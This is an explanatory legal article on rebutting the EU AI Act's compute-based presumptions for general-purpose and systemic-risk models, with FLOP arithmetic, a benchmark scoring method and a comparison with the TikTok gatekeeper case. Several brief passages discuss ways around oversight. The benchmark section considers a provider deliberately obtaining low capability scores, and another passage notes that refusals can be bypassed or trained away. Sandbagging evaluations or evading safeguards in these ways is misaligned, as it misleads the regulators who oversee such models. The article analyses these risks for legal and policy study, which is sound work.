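# Rebutting the presumption that a large AI model is general-purpose: narrow models, internal use and small user bases

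## What does AI law presume about models trained with large amounts of computing power?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Parliament and Council amended it two years later in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Most of the Act concerns AI systems, such as a tool that ranks job applicants, and imposes more duties as the risk of the use grows. Chapter V instead covers general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build their products. The measure for these models is capability, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

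Capability is hard to measure. Training compute, the number of operations used to train a model, is much easier to count and tends to rise with capability. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The EU treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times more, as a sign that it ranks with the most advanced models. A developer may think compute is a misleading measure in its case because its model does only one kind of work, is used only inside the company, or has hardly any users. Whether such an argument can succeed depends first on exactly what the law presumes, which differs between the two figures more than short summaries of the AI Act suggest.

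### How a rebuttable presumption works

A presumption is a legal rule that treats one fact as proved once another has been proved. Suppose a landlord posts a notice to a tenant, who later denies receiving it. The landlord has no way of proving that it arrived. Many legal systems therefore let a court treat the notice as delivered once the landlord proves that he addressed it correctly, paid the postage and posted it. The presumption is rebuttable if the tenant can still defeat it, for instance with a postal record showing that the letter was returned to the sender.

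How much the tenant must do depends on whether the presumption shifts only the burden of production or also the burden of persuasion. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence to raise a real question about the point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court, and the party that carries it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the presumption shifts only the burden of production, the landlord must still prove delivery once the postal record is in evidence. If it shifts both, the tenant must convince the court that the letter did not arrive. Under Rule 301 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case shifts only the burden of production by default. Under section 7 of the UK's Interpretation Act 1978, on service by post, the presumption shifts both, because the letter counts as delivered "unless the contrary is proved".

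Whether an AI developer bears a burden of production or a burden of persuasion could decide a close case, and European law leaves the question somewhat open. The main aid to interpretation is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), hereafter the Guidelines. The Commission, which enforces Chapter V through its AI Office, approved a draft in July 2025 and adopted the final version on 19 November 2025 as C(2025) 7719. The July text placed "the burden of adducing evidence" against the 10^25 presumption on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. That wording sounds like a burden of production. But Article 52(2) of the Act calls for arguments that "demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, which sounds more like a burden of persuasion. The Guidelines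 do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question authoritatively.

### The definition comes first

Neither threshold matters for a model that falls outside the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63). *General-purpose AI models*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, splits the definition into four parts, though a developer trying to show that its model falls outside the definition would want to split it more finely.

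The definition begins with "an AI model" and adds that this includes one "trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". In self-supervision, a model learns from answers already contained in the training data, as when it learns to predict the next word of an existing text. The words "including where" make this kind of training an example and not a condition, so training a model in some other way does not by itself take it outside the definition.

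The model must then display "significant generality". The Act does not define generality, and "significant" makes it a matter of degree, so the test depends mostly on the next element, that the model be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Nearly every word in this phrase could be disputed. "Capable" refers to what the model can do, regardless of what its developer sells it for. "Competently" excludes tasks that the model attempts but does badly. "Distinct" implies that variants of a single task count as one, but there is no rule for counting tasks, so it is unclear whether translation from French and translation from German are one task or two.

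All this holds "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". Placing on the market is the first supply of a model, paid or free, for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. A provider can do this through a software library, an online interface, a download or a physical copy. The model must also be one that "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications", meaning products that others build on it. This again concerns what is possible, so a model that is used in only one product today may still qualify.

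The sentence ends with an exception for models used in "research, development or prototyping activities" before the provider places them on the market. The exception lapses at that point, so arguments about internal use depend on what counts as placing a model on the market.

The definition in Article 3(63) does not mention number of users, revenue, parameter count or amount of compute, so it gives no support to the argument that a model is not general-purpose because it has few users.

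The AI Act links a model's size to its generality in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs of the preamble, which help to interpret the articles but are not binding. Under Recital 98, a model with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) that was trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision "should be considered to display significant generality" and to perform a wide range of tasks competently. Read alone, this looks rather like a separate presumption, and it is the only part of the recital that the Commission quotes in the Guidelines. But the recital opens more tentatively, stating that generality "could, inter alia, also be determined by a number of parameters" (reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 98 Model determination based on parameters*). On that wording, the parameter count is one indicator among several. Recital 99 adds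 that large generative models are "a typical example" of a general-purpose model, because they allow flexible generation of text, audio, images or video. This wording still allows for a large generative model that is not general-purpose.

### Two thresholds, one presumption

The definition gives a company little help in deciding whether its model is general-purpose. The Commission concedes this in the section of the Guidelines headed "When is a model a general-purpose AI model?", where it also says that a precise list of capabilities and tasks is not feasible. It instead offers an "indicative criterion": the training compute must exceed 10^23 FLOP, and the model must be able to generate language, as text (including code) or speech, or images or video from text.

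The second limb limits the criterion to models that generate language, images or video. The Commission reasons that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other type of output brings such a range of abilities. Image and video generators usually do less, but the Commission includes them because they can produce such varied visual content. A weather model trained with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold, does not meet the criterion because it generates none of these things.

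In its questions and answers on the Guidelines, the European Commission describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule". A model that meets it is not general-purpose if it "exceptionally" lacks significant generality or cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks. One of the Commission's examples is a model that only transcribes speech. Conversely, a model that does not meet the criterion is general-purpose if it exceptionally has that breadth.

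The Commission's first proposal was stricter. It released a draft for consultation in April 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), and the working paper for that consultation proposed a rebuttable presumption of general-purpose status at 10^22 FLOP. The final Guidelines raised the figure to 10^23 FLOP and replaced the presumption with the indicative criterion. According to a footnote, the Commission changed the figure because several of the reference models behind the earlier one had used less than 10^23 FLOP but had been trained by academic groups and non-profits purely for research. The Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover.

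The change of label also matters because a non-binding document cannot by itself shift a legal burden onto a company. If the Commission and a developer disagree about whether a model is general-purpose, the question is whether it meets the definition in Article 3(63), and the 10^23 figure is evidence that it does. The Act has no special procedure for contesting general-purpose status, so a developer who decides that its model falls outside the definition runs the risk that the Commission will disagree. A developer above the threshold should still expect to have to justify that decision, because the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines.

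The 10^25 figure has a firmer legal basis because it is in the Act itself. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities when the cumulative compute used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and a general-purpose model that has them is classed as one with systemic risk. The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm, such as lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models. The 10^25 figure also counts more kinds of compute than the 10^23 figure, including compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the consolidated law as at 27 July 2026, shows no sign that the recent amendments changed any of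 this.

Here fact A is the amount of computation used to train the model, and fact B is that the model is among the most advanced. The presumption is rebuttable. When a provider notifies the Commission that its model has crossed or will cross the compute threshold, it may argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk, whatever its training compute, if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

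Article 51(2) applies only to "a general-purpose AI model", so its presumption cannot be used to show that a model is general-purpose. If a weather model took 10^26 FLOP to train and could do nothing but model the weather, no presumption under the Act would apply to it. The developer of a narrow model can therefore argue that the model is not general-purpose, which is a more basic argument than saying its capabilities fall short of the frontier.

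The European Commission has blurred the distinction in its shorter publications. According to a note in its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, models "are considered GPAI" above 10^23 FLOP if they can generate language. The note omits the exceptions, as well as image and video generators. A company that relied on it alone might well conclude that it could not contest the classification.

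The 10^25 threshold stays fixed until it is amended, but the Commission accepts that the capability level meant by "most advanced" will rise as models improve. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April 2026 that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that observers expected tens of models to pass it within months. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Article 51(3) directs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission's undated obligations page describes the figure as "currently under review". The longer the threshold stays the same, the weaker the evidence that a model just above it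 has frontier capabilities, which ought to make rebuttal easier for such models, at least on the merits.

### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

For many language models a developer can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes roughly four more. The approximation suits large "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token.

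Take a model with one billion parameters, the size in recital 98, and 17 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^9 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP

This is almost exactly the first threshold. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is roughly the compute that developers typically spend on training a billion-parameter model with a large amount of data. Under the April proposal, a model of that size would have reached the threshold with 1.7 trillion tokens. To reach 10^25 with 17 trillion tokens, a model would need about 100 billion parameters.

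The fit between the recital and the threshold is loose, though, as the Commission's own figures show. An annex to the July 2025 text gives the compute of eight unnamed models that the Commission treats as having approximately one billion parameters. Model A, a language model, has 3.8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

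Model A has nearly four times as many parameters as the recital mentions, but its training compute is below the threshold. Model C has only 600 million parameters, but training on 36 trillion tokens brings its compute to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the threshold. A developer who looked only at the recital would probably place Model A inside the definition and be unsure about Model C, whereas the indicative criterion suggests that Model A is outside it and Model C is inside. Compute varies by a factor of almost nine across the eight models.

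The Commission's reasons for using compute are mostly practical. Many companies, some of them small, have to find out whether the rules apply to them, so the test should be simple to check. Compute combines the size of the model and the quantity of training data in one number, so one threshold can cover both. Developers can also estimate compute before a large training run, because they have to reserve the hardware in advance, but they can't test a model's abilities until the model exists.

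The Commission nonetheless calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", because compute measures the amount of training, not the variety of what the model learned. For example, the developer of Model G in the annex trained it on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which counts the same in the formula as training on 10 trillion tokens of new text. A company could likewise use 10^24 FLOP to train a model on recordings of speech and end up with an excellent transcriber. The link between compute and capability also changes over time, since better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, a development that Article 51(3) expressly provides for. The Commission may in future take benchmarks, which are standardised tests of what a model can do, into account, but for now it considers a criterion that includes compute the most suitable one available.

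### What a rebuttal is worth

The value of escaping either status depends on the duties attached to it.

| Status of the model | What Chapter V requires of the provider |
|---|---|
| Outside the definition | Nothing |
| General-purpose AI model | Keep technical documentation for the AI Office; give information to companies that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of the training content; appoint a representative in the EU if based elsewhere |
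| General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | All of the above, and also: notify the Commission; evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model and its hardware |

The duties in the middle row are mostly paperwork, which some developers would prefer to avoid because it covers the model's architecture, training data and energy consumption. The duties in the bottom row apply continuously throughout the model's life. A developer who shows that its model is not general-purpose avoids both sets of duties. One who rebuts the 10^25 presumption avoids only those in the bottom row and remains the provider of a general-purpose model.

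Rebutting the presumption of systemic risk helps open-source developers more than others, because it restores their exemption from some of the Act's duties. Developers who publish their model's parameters and make no money from it do not have to prepare technical documentation, provide information to downstream companies or appoint an EU representative, unless the model has systemic risk.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. A few days before it could, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff.

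## How can a provider contest the systemic-risk presumption, and what must it show?

A provider contests the presumption in the same filing it uses to notify the Commission that its model has crossed the compute threshold. Article 52 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 52*, as the law stood on 27 July 2026) gives the provider two weeks to file and sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

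### Notification, often before training

The two-week notification period starts when the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or when "it becomes known that it will be met". For most large models the second trigger will set the date, because developers can estimate compute before training. In the "Notification" section of its Guidelines, the European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate cumulative training compute before the main training run starts, and to notify within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

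A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep monitoring the model's actual and expected compute for as long as the model exists. The Commission treats any further training by the same provider as part of the same model's life, so a model could cross the threshold a year after its release.

In its notification, the provider must give the compute in FLOP to two significant figures and explain how it estimated that figure, including any approximations. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. According to the European Commission, fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover.

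Under Article 52(2), the provider may present arguments against the classification "with its notification". A company that notifies before training has no model to test, but the Commission accepts forecasts in that case, such as benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller training runs. These forecasts are unreliable, and the Commission could reasonably doubt a company that predicts a mediocre result from a training run that will cost it tens of millions of euros.

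A provider that waited for the finished model would have better evidence but would breach the two-week rule. Article 52 neither expressly allows nor forbids adding evidence later. The Commission has no deadline for its decision, so real test results may well be available before it decides.

### From filing to decision

The Commission then accepts or rejects the arguments. Before rejecting them, it must hear the provider, a right under Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It does this by sending the provider a draft of the decision in advance, according to the "Procedure for contesting classification" section of its Guidelines. The provider also has access to the file, subject to confidentiality, and the Commission must give reasons for its decision either way.

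Filing arguments does not suspend any duties. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the duties for models with systemic risk apply from the moment the model met the condition, so a provider that waited for the decision before complying will have been in breach. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when the provider learns of the decision. Even a provider with an excellent case must evaluate its model, assess systemic risks and secure its hardware until then. A slow acceptance could therefore help very little if the model will be on sale for only a year or two.

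Acceptance is also provisional. The provider must notify again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the decision rested on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission may then reverse its acceptance. Further training that made the model much more capable would clearly require a new notification.

Separately, the Commission may designate the model under Article 52(4), on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It bases this decision on the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which cover much more than compute. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision.

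The Commission must publish a list of the models that have systemic risk. If a provider successfully rebutted the presumption, its model would not appear on the list. Article 52 does not require the Commission to publish its decision, so outsiders might never learn that the rebuttal had succeeded.

### Burden and standard of proof

Article 52(3) appears to place the burden of persuasion on the provider. The Commission must reject arguments that are "not sufficiently substantiated" where the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risks. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the provider has not demonstrated this and loses. The Guidelines use softer wording, but the Act prevails over them.

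The standard of proof, meaning how convincing the evidence has to be, is less clear. Article 52(2) requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk. The European Commission restates this in the July text of the Guidelines as arguments "manifestly calling into question this presumption". The legislature used the word "manifestly" in the rebuttal procedure of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, but not in the AI Act's provisions on AI models.

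The word "manifestly" makes the Commission's version stricter in one respect, because the weakness of the presumption has to be plain to see. But "calling into question" makes it more lenient in another, because raising a doubt takes less than demonstrating the opposite. A rebuttal could therefore succeed under either version and fail under the other.

Suppose a company's benchmark results put its model somewhat behind the leaders, and most independent experts agree, but some do not. If "demonstrate" means showing that something is more likely than not, the company may have done enough under the Act, but it has probably not made the point manifest. Now suppose another company's training run failed halfway through, wasting most of the 3 × 10^25 FLOP it used, and the company has not yet tested the resulting model. The failure manifestly calls into question whether compute is a good guide to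 this model's capabilities, but without test results the company can't demonstrate much about them.

The first company's situation is likely to be much more common. Benchmarks give conflicting results, and people disagree about which ones matter, so most evidence will be good but contestable. The Commission's reading is stricter than the Act for evidence of that kind.

Article 52(2) gives the Commission's position some support, because it allows a rebuttal only "exceptionally", which suggests that the legislature expected few to succeed. But that word describes how unusual the qualifying models are, and a rare fact does not always need overwhelming proof. A court hearing a challenge to a rejection would apply the Act, since the Guidelines do not bind courts. Until there is such a case, a provider would be wise to bring evidence that meets both the Act's test and the Guidelines' test.

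### Two arguments with different subjects

What the Act presumes differs slightly from what it lets the provider dispute. Article 51(2) presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. Article 52(2) lets the provider argue that, "although it meets that requirement", the model presents no systemic risks. Read literally, this means a provider could use the procedure only after conceding that its model is among the most advanced.

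The Commission reads it more broadly. Systemic risk is by definition "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, so a model without such capabilities cannot present systemic risk. Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces next to Article 52, supports this reading because it says that a model that meets the threshold should be presumed to have systemic risk, with no intermediate step.

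A provider can therefore argue either that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, or that it is among the most advanced but presents no systemic risk. The European Commission recognises both arguments in its questions and answers.

For the capability argument, the Commission expects benchmark results, achieved or forecast. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that bears on what the model can do:

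- its architecture, number of parameters and training techniques
- the number of training examples and how the provider selected and processed them
- the kinds of input and output it handles
- the tools it will use and how much text it can take in at once

The no-risk argument is much harder to make. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The provider would have to show that its model poses no such risk, while admitting that the model is as capable as any in the world. The Guidelines give no example of a model that would pass, and it is hard to think of one.

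### Why safety measures do not count

Under the European Commission's Guidelines, a provider cannot argue that its model poses no systemic risk because it has made the model safe, for example by training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers or restricting who can use it. The Commission considers such mitigations, whether in place or planned, "not suitable grounds" for escaping the classification, because the underlying risks remain and someone has to keep assessing and mitigating them. The provider can still count these measures towards its duty to mitigate risk under Article 55.

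The main reason to agree with the Commission is that if good filters removed the classification, they would also remove the legal duty to have them. A company could install filters, win its rebuttal and then switch them off. Safety measures also fail when users find ways around refusals, or when a thief copies the parameters and gets the model without the filters that run on the company's servers. The Act's text also supports the Commission's position, since the absence of risk must be due to the model's "specific characteristics", and a filter on a server is not really a characteristic of the model.

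A provider could reply that the procedure already deals with the risk that safeguards will be switched off. After an acceptance decision, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change, so the Commission could accept a rebuttal based on filters and reopen the case if the provider removed them. This weakens the circularity objection considerably. The duty to notify helps less when safeguards fail unnoticed, because a provider outside the classification would no longer have to test them or report serious incidents, and neither it nor the Commission would be likely to discover the failure. The Commission's position therefore seems right for filters, refusals and access controls.

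It is harder to defend for measures that change what the model is able to do. For example, a provider that removes virology from the training data for safety reasons also makes the model less capable. The Commission lists "data curation and processing techniques" among the information relevant to capabilities. The provider therefore seems able to cite the removal as evidence of weaker capabilities, but not as a mitigation.

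A better test would be whether someone with the parameters could easily restore the ability. A little extra training is often enough to undo refusals, whereas teaching a model a missing field takes more data and effort. Rebutting the presumption would still not be easy under this test, because a model that matches the best in everything except virology is still among the most advanced and may be just as useful for cyberattacks.

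### A model that others have overtaken

The capability argument looks most promising for a model that exceeds the Act's compute threshold but has ordinary capabilities compared with other models on the market. The bar for "the most advanced models" rises as models improve, while the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP.

The gap between the threshold and the compute used to train leading models has grown quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. Its estimate for xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central projection that the compute of the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, a model trained with as much compute as today's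 largest will have about a fifth of the leader's compute in a year and about a twentieth in two.

The Commission will consider whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", how far its compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and how well that compute indicates its rank.

Because the comparison is fixed at the time of notification, a company that notifies before training has to compare its future model with today's leading models, even though the leading models will be more advanced by the time its own is finished. This makes its case a little harder than it should be.

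A provider is in a worse position if its model was at the frontier when it notified the Commission but fell behind afterwards. Its chance to contest the presumption came with the notification, and the reassessment procedure in Article 52(5) covers only models that the Commission has designated under Article 52(4). The provider could argue that its model no longer meets the condition in Article 51 because the standard has risen, but Article 52 contains no procedure for hearing that claim. Two equally capable models could therefore end up with different duties in 2027 because one provider notified in 2025 and the other in 2027.

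One can also object in principle to exempting models from the systemic-risk rules because better ones have overtaken them. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not lose that ability when a competitor releases a better model. If Chapter V is meant to prevent harm, an absolute test of capability seems more sensible than a relative one.

The usual answer is that an old model adds little risk once stronger ones are available to everybody. This is convincing only if the stronger models are at least as easy to misuse. If they have good safeguards while anyone can download the old model, the old model may be more dangerous.

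But the legislature chose the relative test, and a provider is entitled to rely on it. If an old model is dangerous, the Commission can designate it based on its impact as well as its capabilities.

### How to measure "most advanced"

The Act does not explain how to rank models or how many of them count as the most advanced. The most detailed proposal comes from a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, which published it as the work of outside experts and not as the Commission's position. The study, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), suggests combining a model's results on several benchmarks into one score and comparing it with the score of a reference model.

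They tested 33 models on four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour), MATH-level-5 (the hardest problems in a mathematics collection) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They then combined the scores using principal component analysis, a standard statistical method for summarising many measurements with a few.

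The analysis treats each model as a point in space, with one coordinate for each of the four benchmarks. It first puts the benchmarks on a common scale, so that a test with widely scattered scores does not dominate, and then finds the line along which the points are most spread out. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so this line runs roughly from weak models to strong ones, and a model's position along it serves as a measure of general capability.

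The line captured 69% of the variation between the models and gave this formula, in which each benchmark score is a fraction between 0 and 1:

Score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

Here M is the result on MMLU-Pro, G on GPQA-diamond, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval. An average model scores zero. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99, as an illustrative borderline, so a model scoring 0.99 or higher would count as having high-impact capabilities. Comparing their scores with Epoch AI's compute estimates shows that compute predicted the ranking poorly.

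| Model | Training compute (FLOP), from Epoch AI | Score, from Hobbhahn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | Probably below 10^25 | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large (November 2024) | 2.1 × 10^25, for Mistral Large 2, of which it is an update | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 |

Epoch AI inferred the compute figure for GPT-4o from benchmark scores, and the figure for Mistral partly from them, so both should be treated with caution. The comparison between Qwen and Llama does not have this problem. Meta used almost five times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B as Alibaba did for Qwen2.5-72B, yet Llama came out below the borderline and Qwen above it. On this evidence, the presumption would have wrongly covered Llama and failed to cover Qwen.

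To save effort, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose testing in steps. A model that scores under 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. The rest would take GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with illustrative cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass this step would need the expensive tests, such as solving real software problems.

The researchers also checked whether the ranking depended on their choices. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Dropping any one benchmark gave values between 0.91 and 0.93, and dropping two gave values between 0.80 and 0.88.

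They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. That seems true of the ranking as a whole, but a provider cares about one model's place in it. Mistral's model missed the borderline by 0.05, which corresponds to about three of the 198 questions in GPQA-diamond. Rerunning the test might erase a gap that small, so nobody could call it manifest.

The results also depend heavily on how well the tester runs the test. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranked third from bottom because it repeatedly ran out of tokens before giving an answer. The researchers disclose this and present their figures as a proof of concept.

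A provider that wants a low score could arrange the same thing deliberately. As safeguards, the paper proposes exact testing instructions, hidden test questions, a ban on training the model on the benchmark in either direction, and a rule that the regulator's result prevails if the regulator gets much better performance with the same method. It also expects companies to avoid low scores to protect their reputation. This safeguard looks weaker in a rebuttal, because the provider sends its scores to the Commission and customers may never see them.

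### A model at 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Take a company that plans a dense language model with 200 billion parameters and 19 trillion training tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.9 × 10^13) ≈ 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, so the company has two weeks to notify. It reports 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, explains the multiplication and adds any other compute that counts, such as compute for generating synthetic data. It files its capability argument with the notification. The argument would include a description of the model and its data, scores from smaller models trained in the same way, a forecast for the full model based on those scores, and a comparison with the leading models on the market.

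Suppose the forecast is 76% on MMLU-Pro, 58% on GPQA-diamond, 75% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval. In the JRC study's formula:

(2.60 × 0.76) + (3.27 × 0.58) + (2.30 × 0.75) + (1.98 × 0.90) − 5.25 ≈ 2.13

Whether the model has high-impact capabilities depends on the reference model. It clearly does if the reference is GPT-4o, which scores 0.99. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o as of February 2025, but they note that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. Their table includes neither, but it does include an early version of o1, which scores 2.79. The company's model scores 0.66 below that. To close the gap, it would need another 20 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, which is far more than noise.

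Changing the reference model matters just as much for the 33 models in the study. Nine of them score at least as high as GPT-4o, but only two score at least as high as the early o1. Five months of progress would have moved seven of the nine out of the most advanced class without any change to the models themselves.

By late 2026 the same model would be further behind, so the company's argument should be stronger. But the company could not rely on these four benchmarks to prove it. The researchers suspected in 2025 that the best models were already close to the maximum score on MMLU-Pro and HumanEval, and a test cannot measure how far ahead the leading models are if they all score near the maximum. The researchers recommend replacing such benchmarks, and revising the reference model, every six months.

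The company would do better to use a measure that someone keeps up to date, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a November 2026 revision of the index improved its uncertainty estimates and allowed direct comparisons between models. Both changes would help a provider that has to show a clear gap.

The Commission has not adopted the JRC study's method, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether it would be a suitable legal test, so the company must choose its own benchmarks and reference models and defend the choice. The Commission could answer that a model can score below the leading models on average and still match them in one dangerous field. A single combined score would hide this, so a careful filing would include separate results for biology, chemistry and hacking.

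### How many models are above the threshold, and will it move?

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. It thought another 22 were probably below that threshold but could not rule them out. It found none in audio generation, biology or game-playing, so at that point the presumption mattered almost entirely to developers of language and video models. The number of models above the threshold must have grown a good deal since.

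Forecasts suggest that the threshold will soon cover many models that are far from the frontier. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a low scenario of 10 and a high scenario of 80. If the central figure is right, some 30 models will each have used more than four times as much compute as the company's 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Few of those can be among the most advanced in any ordinary sense, and if all their providers filed rebuttals, a procedure meant for exceptional cases would be used routinely.

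Raising the threshold would be simpler, and the Commission can do it through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. In July 2025 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would brief the member states on its plans that September, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed the review among that year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to a change. As of 27 July 2026, the legal threshold was still 10^25.

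The same internal note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, so providers may wait some time for an official way to measure capability. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the company in the example would no longer face the presumption, but the Commission could still designate its model.

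## What happened when companies tried to rebut a similar presumption in EU platform law?

The Commission's demand that a provider "manifestly" call the presumption into question appears to come from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 regulation on large online platforms. The DMA puts duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. Like the AI Act, it sets a presumption based on figures, in this case that a company is a gatekeeper, and lets the company argue against it. Companies have done so since July 2023, with mixed results, and the EU's courts have begun to rule on the outcomes.

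### From user numbers to gatekeeper status

A gatekeeper has to meet three requirements, which the DMA states in words. For each of them it also sets numerical thresholds that trigger a presumption. The General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2024), which concerns TikTok, sets them out:

| Requirement | When the DMA presumes it |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
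| A core platform service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three financial years |

Core platform services include search engines, web browsers, social networks and operating systems. The AI Act also uses the figure of 10,000 business users, though not in its compute presumption.

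Article 3(5) of the DMA lets a company contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission. The company may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate" that it "exceptionally" does not meet the requirements because of the circumstances in which its service operates. Article 52(2) of the AI Act uses nearly the same words. The DMA also has a step that the AI Act lacks. If the arguments do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions, the Commission may reject them straight away. If they do, it may open a market investigation and decide at the end.

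### Why TikTok lost

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, filed its notification and arguments against the presumption on 3 July 2023. The Commission rejected the arguments without an investigation and designated ByteDance as a gatekeeper on 5 September. TikTok had 125 million end users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold. ByteDance sued in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, and lost in July 2024 in case T-1077/23.

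ByteDance argued that it had little impact on the EU market because its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion in all three years and most of its market value came from China. The Commission dismissed the turnover figure as irrelevant because ByteDance had met the alternative threshold of market value. The General Court found that this was an error of law, because low turnover could count alongside other evidence. It could not rebut the presumption alone, since a company would then have to meet both thresholds for the presumption to apply. The error did not change the outcome because ByteDance had no other convincing evidence. ByteDance could use money from China to expand in Europe, and it had not proved that cultural or regulatory barriers hindered this.

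ByteDance also claimed that TikTok had no ecosystem, meaning a set of connected services that makes it harder for users to leave and for rivals to compete. It offered little support for this, although it was in the best position to list its own European services and explain how they were connected. In any case, TikTok had grown to about half the size of Facebook and of Instagram within a few years, so the lack of an ecosystem could hardly have held it back.

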